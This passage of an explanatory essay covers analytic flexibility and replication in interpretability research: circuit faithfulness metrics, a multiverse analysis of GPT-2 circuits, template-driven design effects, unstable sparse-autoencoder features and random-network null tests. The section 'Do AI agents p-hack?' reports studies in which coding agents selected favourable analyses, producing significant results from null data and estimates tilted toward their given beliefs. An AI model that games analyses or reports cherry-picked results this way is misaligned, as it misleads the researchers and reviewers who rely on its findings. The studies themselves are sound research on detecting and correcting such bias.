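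| Corrupted inputs | Which altered sentences supply the replacement values | Which brand of decaf to serve |
| Evaluation metric | How to score the finished circuit | Which memory score to report |
| Size threshold | How well a circuit must score to be accepted, which determines its size | Where to set the cut-off for excluding people |
| Prompt variant | How to word the test sentences | Which word list to use |
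| Seed | Which test sentences the computer samples | Which people end up in the sample |

Researchers who run experiments on AI agents have some of the same options. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* notes that they can test many metrics and report the best one, or run different numbers of samples and report the results selectively.

### How one score can change

Researchers often summarise a circuit with a faithfulness score, the percentage of the network's behaviour that the circuit preserves. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and reported scores above 100% and below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit ranks "Mary" further ahead of "John" than the full network does, and a negative score means it ranks "John" ahead.

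Some of the differences in scores came from the method of removing the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every word also gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit left out.

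The circuit's score even depended on whether researchers averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a lead of 4 points on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit gives it leads of 3 and 0.3. Averaging the leads first and then dividing gives 1.65 / 2.05, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores, and that some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

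Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that those extreme values mostly occur when the full network's preference is close to zero, so that a small gap becomes a huge percentage. They consider this variation largely benign. Their finding doesn't explain why the choice of ablation method changes a circuit's typical score.

A different choice of method can also change the question being answered. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its edges carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, and the network fails. Replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under the first method but not the second, and neither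 answer is wrong. Likewise, two psychologists may get different results if one compares coffee with water and the other compares it with decaf, because they are studying different effects.

Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same one, so an 87% in one paper may not mean the same as an 87% in another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect from one decision. Some researchers keep only the edges their algorithm selected, while others keep every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge. The second approach raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

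### A multiverse analysis of circuits

Mahale's preprint, dated August 2026, goes further by varying all seven choices together. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool would describe the same network the same way. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and these documents would be of little use if another analyst could defend an incompatible description.

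The preregistered multiverse analysis covered GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. It combined seven discovery objectives, seven ablation operators, up to four kinds of corrupted input, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds. Mahale took every option from a published implementation. The combinations gave 18,480 specifications, but one discovery objective crashed every time because of a software error, which left 15,840.

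For each circuit, a program then produced a short claim about where most of the circuit was (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible claims occurred. In 8,279 cases no circuit passed the threshold, so only 7,561 specifications produced a claim.

Mahale measured disagreement with a **flip rate**, the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different claims. If N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give claim c, the flip rate is

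F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that disagree. Suppose ten specifications place a behaviour in early layers five times, late layers three times and middle layers twice. Of the 45 possible pairs, 10 agree on early layers, 3 on late and 1 on middle. The other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

The flip rate for the 7,561 real specifications was 73.2%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of them, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in early layers, while another 28.5% indicated a sparse circuit mainly in late layers. Two analysts could therefore make defensible choices and give a regulator opposite accounts of where the same network does the same task.

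The maximum flip rate depends on the number of claims available. It is about 89% with nine equally common claims and about 50% with two. The red-card teams split 20 to 9 over statistical significance, which gives a flip rate of 44%. That is close to the maximum for a yes-or-no conclusion, so we can't infer from the raw percentages that circuits are much less stable than the red-card result.

### How much of the 73% survives?

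Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would fall if every analyst made one of the choices the same way, by comparing only specifications that share that choice. In the toy case, suppose five specifications used one metric and gave four "early" claims and one "late". The other five used a second metric and gave one "early", two "late" and two "middle". Of the 20 pairs that share a metric, 12 disagree, so fixing the metric would lower the flip rate from 69% to 60%.

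In the real data, fixing the evaluation metric lowered the flip rate to 59.4%. Fixing any one of the other choices left it above 70%, and fixing the seed hardly changed it. Although the metric affected the claims most, it accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in the circuits' size, while ablation operators and corrupted inputs together accounted for 78.8%. A standards body that looked only at size might therefore standardise the ablation operator and leave most of the disagreement in place.

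The biggest complication is circuit size, which is part of the claim and ranges from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 edges. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.1%, which is still above the preregistered 20% threshold for instability.

The contradiction between claims about early and late layers also partly reflects differences in circuit size. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, that the circuit is distributed and in early layers, and they must account for about two-thirds of such claims. Someone comparing one of these circuits with a ten-edge circuit in late layers would probably notice the difference in size before the difference in layers.

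However, 27% is probably too low for the circuits researchers would find most useful. It is an average over all pairs of the same size, and more than a third of those are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagree. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate is between 34% and 58%. Researchers who want a compact explanation would normally look for circuits in this range, since 2,000 edges is about 6% of the network.

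Mahale then compared the discovered circuits with random ones. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits were less stable, with a flip rate of 73.2% compared with 67.7% for random circuits. At fixed size, they were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%. When size was removed from the claim, the rates were 27.1% for discovered circuits and 38.2% for random ones. The algorithms therefore find something about the network that random selection does not.

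The advantage of discovered circuits over random ones comes from circuits of 200 edges or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits gave more consistent claims than discovered ones. A large random circuit touches almost every component, so it nearly always gets the same description. A low flip rate can therefore occur simply because the circuits are too spread out to be described differently.

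The 4% median overlap between circuits reflects differences in size as well as disagreement about which edges matter. Overlap here is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.1%. Based on Mahale's counts, nearly half of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more. These pairs could not overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

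Mahale's other decisions also affected the result. The threshold rejected 52.3% of specifications, but unevenly across metrics. Almost every specification produced a circuit under comprehensiveness, which measures how much the network's performance drops without the circuit. Under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works by itself, 77.9% produced none. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%.

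Many of the accepted circuits also performed poorly. The smallest got only about half of the test sentences right, while the largest got about 95%. Each setting may be defensible on its own, but a researcher who got a ten-edge circuit with 51% accuracy might well have changed the settings before publishing. So the multiverse probably includes some specifications that careful analysts would have rejected.

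Mahale designed and preregistered the program that turned circuits into claims, but a different program would give a different flip rate. Nine alternative ways of dividing circuits by size gave rates from 70% to 77%. Dropping size from the claims while still letting it vary gave 57%. These checks suggest that the exact cut-offs matter little, but they don't test a fundamentally different way of describing circuits, such as by what each component does.

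The study is also a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. The results are good evidence that an analyst's choices can change the conclusion about this task in GPT-2 small, but weak evidence about how often that happens in interpretability research.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

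Two circuits can contain different edges and still describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked well on the other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

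If Mahale's circuits were also interchangeable, the flip rate might show only that there are several ways to describe the same mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether different circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed 60% of the time, almost exactly what their accuracy rates would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

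That conclusion seems right for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't contradict Makou and colleagues. They used one discovery method and chose settings that gave fairly accurate circuits, whereas Mahale varied the method and kept many inaccurate circuits. Circuits that fail often will naturally fail on different sentences. A more informative test would compare only circuits that perform the task well.

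Good performance wouldn't show that a circuit is the only explanation, though. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for dissimilar circuits for the Mary and John task. They found two that were each 100% accurate but shared only 4.1% of their edges. Both had between 1,100 and 1,300 edges, so a difference in size can't explain the low overlap. The evidence from such tests may not be enough to identify a single explanation, a problem known as non-identifiability.

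### Other methods and larger models

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters. They tested the effects of the data and the method separately. For the data, they created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the circuit search on each. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The average overlap was 79% with fresh examples from the same source and 80% with paraphrased prompts.

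Changing the method could have a much larger effect. Méloux and colleagues searched one Llama model for the circuit that makes it complete a date range with a later year. Two versions of the same algorithm, which combined scores and replaced activations differently, produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 8.6%. Both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on about 20% of examples, so neither was clearly better.

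For the Mary and John task, a different pair of methods gave an overlap of 7.1%. This is weaker evidence because the circuits had fewer than ten edges each and their predictions differed from the full model's on about 69% of examples. Neither circuit explains the behaviour, so the instability matters less.

Better algorithms can remove some of this variation. Wu and colleagues proposed a new way to score edges and tested it on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. When they took new samples of sentences, it produced circuits at least as consistent as those from a leading existing method, and often more so.

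Results from the new method still depended on how prompts were worded. For GPT-2 small's choice between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Mahale found that prompts made little difference, but tested only two variants, and Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase prompts for the verb task. A researcher who tries only a few wordings may therefore miss the ones that change the result.

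In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied the largest models in this group of studies, though at 2 to 4 billion parameters they are still small compared with leading chatbots. They applied two scoring methods to five models and six tasks, keeping the top 10% of components for each example. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method could therefore affect the circuit more than the task did.

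One reason is that this method strongly favours MLP blocks, the components that process the information at each position after the attention heads have moved it there. In two of the models, these blocks made up more than 93% of the circuit. A method this biased will find similar circuits for almost any task, so it will look reliable to an analyst who uses no other method. Typically, 89% of the components in an individual example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani found the problem only by comparing tasks and methods.

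### Flexibility without p-values

The comparison with psychology is inexact because many interpretability papers don't use significance tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that p-hacking is possible in any study that uses a language model to produce data for a hypothesis test. Circuit researchers usually have no significance threshold to pass, but they can still choose the most persuasive score or example.

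Suppose a researcher tests one circuit with five ablation methods and gets faithfulness scores of 35%, 60%, 72%, 87% and 130%. If she reports only the 87%, her paper will be accurate, but readers will think the circuit explains most of the behaviour. She might sincerely believe this method is the best. She could also show a sentence on which every component behaves as her explanation predicts and leave out sentences on which some don't.

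We can't calculate how much this raises her false-positive rate, as Simmons and colleagues did for psychologists, because her method has no nominal 5% error rate to start from. A psychologist's false positive is an effect that doesn't exist, but GPT-2 small does complete the sentence with "Mary", so something inside it must produce that answer. The researcher might instead credit the wrong components, or present one of several workable circuits as the only one. She might also merge separate mechanisms, which a high faithfulness score can't rule out. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that existing methods return a single circuit even when the data mix two tasks that the model handles in distinct ways.

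Comparing a circuit with random ones is a partial substitute for a significance test. Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random circuits that had the same number of edges, and theirs always performed better. But this test is easy to pass. If five analysts found five different circuits, all five could beat the random ones.

### Does variation show selective reporting?

Mahale's flip rate measures how many different claims a researcher could have defended, not how researchers chose the claims they published. Two analysts who each picked one specification in advance and reported it in full would be just as likely to contradict each other. The red-card teams also reached different conclusions, although they had little reason to prefer one answer.

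The use of seven different methods in Miller and colleagues' comparison also has two possible explanations. Each team may have tried several methods and kept the one that scored best, or the young field may not yet have agreed on a standard. Wang and colleagues did report tests on which their circuit did badly, which a team intent on a flattering result would have left out.

The more claims vary across defensible specifications, the more damage selective reporting could do. If 95% of specifications gave the same claim, a researcher would have to search hard to find a different one. In Mahale's data, the most common claim accounts for only 41% of specifications, so a researcher could easily reach several incompatible claims without doing anything that looks unusual.

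To find out whether researchers report their analyses selectively, someone would need a record of the analyses they ran but did not publish. Franco and colleagues had such a record for the TESS survey experiments. For circuits, the record would have to include every specification a team tried and the scores it decided not to report.

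## Do cheap, fully observable networks remove the small-sample problem?

Interpretability researchers can easily test many inputs. But a study of 10,000 sentences may cover only ten sentence templates and a single network, so its effective sample can be much smaller than 10,000. Because each experiment takes little compute, researchers can also easily search thousands of components and report the most striking one.

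### What gets easier

An interpretability researcher can generate 10,000 sentences per group with a short program. If the sentences were independent, she would have 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.04, while a psychologist with 64 people per group has that much power only for effects of 0.5 or more. The interpretability researcher therefore has little excuse for reporting the kind of exaggerated effects that come from studies with 20 people per group.

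An interpretability researcher can run a model on the same sentence with and without a particular attention head, whereas a psychologist can't give someone coffee and decaf at the same moment. The researcher can also record every activation, so she doesn't have to guess in advance which measurements she will need. If she notices an unexpected pattern, she can often generate new sentences and test the pattern on them the same afternoon.

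### What is the sample a sample of?

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a common mistake in studies of language. Suppose a researcher asks 100 people to read ten nouns and ten verbs, and they read the nouns faster. If she treats only the people as a random sample, her p-value applies only to new people reading the same 20 words. The ten nouns she chose might be unusually familiar. Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" because the analysis treats the words as fixed while the conclusion is about nouns and verbs in general.

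Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

Brain-imaging researchers later made the same mistake. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 randomly chosen experiments and found that 63 should have allowed for differences between stimuli, such as individual faces or words. They knew of no original study that had done so. In their reanalysis of existing datasets, the usual method had inflated most test statistics by 50% to 200%.

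In their simulations, testing more people made the inflation worse. With moderate differences between stimuli, the usual method exaggerated the evidence far more with 64 people and 16 stimuli than with 16 people and 64 stimuli. Extra participants give a more precise estimate of how people respond to those 16 stimuli, but no information about other stimuli. An interpretability researcher who generates more sentences from the same few templates has the same problem.

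Tal Yarkoni, one of the three, extended the objection to all of psychology in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He argued that a statistical test can support a verbal hypothesis only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. A researcher who tests GPT-2 small on one kind of sentence and draws a conclusion about "language models" doesn't meet this condition.

Interpretability researchers can sample several different things, and each supports a different claim.

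| What the researcher varies | What she can learn |
|---|---|
| Inputs from one template | How this network handles sentences of that form |
| Templates | Whether the finding holds however the task is worded |
| Random seeds of a tool, such as a sparse autoencoder | Whether the finding depends on one training run of the tool |
| Random seeds of the network | Whether networks trained in the same way usually develop the mechanism |
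| Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training | When the mechanism appears and whether it lasts |
| Model families, such as GPT-2 and Llama | Whether the mechanism is common among language models |

### Ten thousand prompts from ten templates

We can calculate how much information a researcher loses by reusing templates. Suppose she generates 1,000 prompts from each of ten templates and measures how much ablating a head changes the network's score on each prompt. Suppose also that results from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, which means that 30% of the variation in her results comes from differences between templates.

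With m prompts per template and a within-template correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the **design effect**:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here that is 1 + 999 × 0.3, or about 301. Dividing 10,000 by 301 gives 33, so her 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
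|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 301 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 31 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3.7 | 2,703 |

If she had stopped at 100 prompts, she would already have had the equivalent of 27 independent ones. The other 9,900 added only about six more, and writing more templates would have helped far more.

If she treats all 10,000 prompts as independent, her standard error will be about 17 times too small. Suppose ablating the head raises the score on some templates and lowers it on others, but has no average effect across all possible templates. She would still get a significant result about 91% of the time. A simple remedy is to average the results within each template and analyse the ten averages.

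Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for the Mary and John task. With the same correlation of 0.3, their 100,000 sentences would give about as much information as 50 independent ones. The small effective sample matters little for their claim that GPT-2 small can do the task, because the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. It could matter more for a claim about a particular head, if the head's role depends on the sentence's structure.

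Other researchers have found that wording can change the explanation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 32 variants of four tasks, including versions of the Mary and John task with three people or in the passive voice. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer, so a researcher has to test a circuit on the new variant. Where neither circuit in a pair worked on the other's variant, the median overlap among their top edges was 0.45, compared with 0.54 where both did.

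### Do findings carry over to other networks?

A researcher can write any number of templates and still have studied only one network. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a network trained from another seed, or at earlier stages of training.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how small language models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. They compared versions of Pythia-14M that differed only in random seed. The models' ability to interpret ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the attention heads most responsible for it were in different layers. A claim that this ability depends on particular kinds of heads might therefore hold across seeds even if a claim about their layer does not.

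Some mechanisms seem to be common. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar circuits across models and scales. Its example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

Researchers don't yet have a good way to predict which findings will transfer between models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks a coherent theory of this and that researchers must first decide what makes two circuits "the same". For example, two networks might use the same kind of attention head in different layers, or develop it at the same point in training. Trott found that the heads developed at very consistent times across seeds of the same model, and that this timing was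 highly correlated across models.

Testing several networks gives less assurance if the researcher can choose which results to report. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* describes a simulation that tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to make estimates too close to a number just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could truthfully report consistent anchoring in three models from different families, even though most of the other combinations would not support that conclusion.

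### Different features from the same network

Results can change with the seed even when the network stays the same, because researchers also train some of their tools. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two features had detecting weights that pointed in similar directions and write-back weights that did too.

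For Pythia-160M, only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted which texts would activate it. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. A clear interpretation is therefore not good evidence that a feature would appear again. A researcher who finds no feature for, say, deception in one autoencoder also can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

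The low overlap partly depends on the kind of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose got more consistent features from an older design than from the newer "TopK" design, which keeps only a fixed number of features active at once. Smaller autoencoders and longer training also increased the overlap.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the differences are less damaging than they look. The team trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, though most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two teams used different networks, autoencoder sizes and matching rules.

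Removing the stable features also harmed the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space in each run. A claim about any one of these features, however, depends on the run that produced it.

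### When one network is enough

A researcher who wants to know how one deployed chatbot works doesn't need to study any others. If a safety team claims that a mechanism in this model makes it refuse dangerous requests, the claim is no weaker if another company's model works differently. Psychologists can rarely limit a study to one subject, because few readers want to know how coffee affects one particular student.

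The reply is right, but it addresses only part of the sampling problem. The team still needs prompts that represent what users will ask, including requests worded in ways the team didn't think of. If the team used a sparse autoencoder, it needs to check whether training another one would lead to the same conclusion. It should also repeat the tests when the company updates the model, because its claim was about the earlier version.

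The argument doesn't work for GPT-2 small. Almost everyone who studies it hopes to learn about language models in general, and for that purpose it is a sample of one.

### Searching thousands of features

Complete access to a network also gives researchers more chances to mistake noise for a real effect. Suppose a researcher wants to find which of a sparse autoencoder's 65,536 features respond to legal language. She compares each feature's average activation on 100 legal texts and 100 other texts, and counts p-values below .05 as significant. Even if none of the features responds to legal language, she should expect about 3,277 significant results (65,536 × 0.05).

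If the features are independent, the smallest p-value will typically be about .00001, and the feature with that p-value will appear to have an effect of about d = 0.64. If she then shows readers the legal texts on which it was most active, they may find the example persuasive.

If 600 features really do respond to legal language and she detects them all, she will also pick up about 3,247 that don't, so only 16% of her discoveries will be real. The PPV formula gives the same low figure because the prior is very low.

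*Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05 / 65,536, or about .0000008. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The test is strict, but it is practical when data are easy to collect. With 100 texts per group, a feature would need an observed effect of about 0.72 to pass, compared with only about 0.22 with 1,000 per group.

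The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the discoveries. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank) / 65,536. She accepts the feature with that p-value and every feature ranked before it. In the example with 600 real features, she would accept about 31 false ones instead of 3,247.

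*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows what can happen without such a correction. It tests many directions in the activations of a language model with random weights, using 300 film reviews, and finds some that correlate "significantly" with whether a review is positive. According to the paper, these correlations should disappear after either correction.

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the researcher counts all her tests, including those on layers and datasets she gave up on. It is often simpler to search freely and then confirm the best candidates on new texts. If she picks 20 features, she can test them on those texts with a threshold of 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, however many features she looked at before. This may take her only a few minutes of computing time, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit new participants.

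She should take the new texts from other sources. If all her legal texts came from one court's website, a feature might respond to that court's formatting rather than to legal language, and testing it on more pages from the same site would reinforce the mistake.

### Do AI agents p-hack?

AI agents can now write the code for an analysis, run it and try something else, so searching through many analyses takes even less effort. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether agents select favourable results. They simulated randomised trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the statistical model.

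Four leading agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often agents p-hack when asked to test a specific hypothesis. But researchers could easily make the same kind of request without intending to cheat.

Some agents tried to correct for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem. If an agent looks at the data, picks six promising outcomes and corrects for six tests, the correction doesn't account for how it picked the six.

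*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents opposing beliefs, for example that immigration reduces or increases support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a striking result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

On average, the agents' estimates favoured the beliefs they had been given. This bias was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which result to report. A smaller bias appeared even after Miao and colleagues had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

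These analyses would be hard for a reviewer to catch. Across four research questions, 86% of them passed another AI system's check for major errors. In a sample of 40, 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found less cause for concern. Claude Code and Codex each tested the claim that immigration reduces support for social policy in 20 independent runs. Telling an agent what the researcher believed changed its methods and how it described the results, but not the average estimates or the final verdicts. The findings may differ because Miao and colleagues required every agent to produce 100 results and choose among them, which gave the agent's belief more opportunity to affect the outcome.

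Agents do have one advantage over human analysts, which is that researchers can reset them and find out what they would have done with different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each to get a p-value. They then rerun the agent on some of these samples and record how often it chooses the same analysis, separately for samples where the p-value is at least as low as the original and samples where it is higher.

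If the original p-value is u, and the agent repeats its choice with probability a₁ on the favourable samples and a₀ on the others, the corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

Suppose an agent reports p = .02, and repeats its choice of analysis on 60% of the favourable samples but 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196), or about .058, so the result is no longer significant. If the agent chose the same analysis equally often on both kinds of sample, the p-value would stay at .02. In the simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%.

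These studies tested agents on social and medical data, so we don't know how often agents would select favourable results when searching for features or circuits. The correction also needs a valid p-value, which many circuit studies don't have. A researcher could still reset the agent, give it new prompts, and see whether it finds the same circuit. She could also publish the agent's log so readers could see the analyses it tried but didn't report.

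## Can an interpretability result rerun exactly and still be wrong?

An interpretability result can easily rerun exactly and still be wrong. A trained network is a fixed set of numbers, so a researcher who runs the same code on the same sentences with the same random seed should get the same result, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If her method is flawed, she will get the same wrong answer every time.

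An exact rerun can reveal missing data and coding mistakes, as it did for many of the papers that Miske and colleagues checked. But a successful rerun is little evidence that the conclusion is right.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using a network's activations. The probe is right 75% of the time, and she concludes that the network has learned to detect sentiment. A colleague who reruns her code will also get 75%. If he collects new reviews, he will probably get about 75% again, so the result replicates. But her conclusion doesn't follow if a probe would also reach 75% on a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything, and neither of his checks tests for that.

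### The dead salmon

In a famous example from neuroscience, an analysis found brain activity in a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe the experiment in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They had bought the fish at a market an hour before the scan, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. While it was in the scanner, they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling.

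A scanner of this kind divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. Bennett and colleagues compared the signal in each of 8,064 voxels during the photographs with the signal during rest. They counted voxels as active if p was below .001 and they formed a cluster of at least three. Sixteen voxels passed, and one cluster was inside the salmon's brain cavity.

With 8,064 independent tests at a threshold of .001, we would expect about eight false positives, so 16 active voxels are not remarkable. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for multiple testing, none remained, even at a much more lenient threshold of .25.

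Many researchers had assumed that a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size gave enough protection against false positives. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 347 of 490 brain-imaging studies in five journals (71%) had corrected for multiple testing. The rest had not, although all the major software packages included a correction.

Anyone who reran the uncorrected analysis on the saved scan would find the same 16 voxels. Scanning a second salmon would probably expose the mistake, because chance would put the active voxels somewhere else. Interpretability researchers can't always count on new data to expose a mistake, as the film-review example shows.

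### Comparing a network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a "dead salmon" when a researcher runs a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. The system is usually a network with random weights. Some of these false findings disappear after a correction for multiple tests, as they did for the real salmon. The harder cases are results that are far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

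The paper proposes a test for these cases. The researcher builds a number of null models, B, which keep the network's structure but lack the mechanism she claims to have found. She applies her whole method to each of them, then compares the scores with the one from the real network:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

The formula adds 1 because it counts the real network along with the null models. If the real network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so the chance that it came first would be 1 / (B + 1).

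| Null models (B) | Null scores at least as high as the real one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | .048 |
| 20 | 1 | .095 |
| 100 | 0 | .0099 |
| 100 | 4 | .0495 |
| 100 | 5 | .059 |

With 20 null models, the real network has to beat all of them to reach significance at .05. With 100, as many as four can match or beat it. Using fewer null models doesn't raise the false-positive rate above 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

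She may need many more null models if she runs several tests. If she trains a probe on each of 12 layers, her threshold with a Bonferroni correction is about .0042. With 100 null models, the lowest possible p-value is .0099, so no layer could pass. She would need at least 239. This is often feasible, because she can create a null model by randomising the weights, without training another network.

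The choice of null model determines what she can conclude. She can randomise every weight to test whether her score depends on training at all, or randomise only one block of layers to test whether it depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels on the film reviews shows how well a probe would do if the labels were unrelated to the reviews, but a probe can beat that baseline even on a network with random weights.

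### Which probing results survive?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. The first two use BERT, Google's 2018 language model. For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a probe on every layer. All the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. The later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks, so a larger study might find a difference there.

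The second task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. Only these layers were still significantly more accurate when compared with the random networks, and their lead was much smaller than it had been over the simpler baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

For the third task, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. They kept the model's embeddings, the numbers it looks up for each token before any other processing, and randomised the layers that follow. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe can predict. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better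 than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last few layers.

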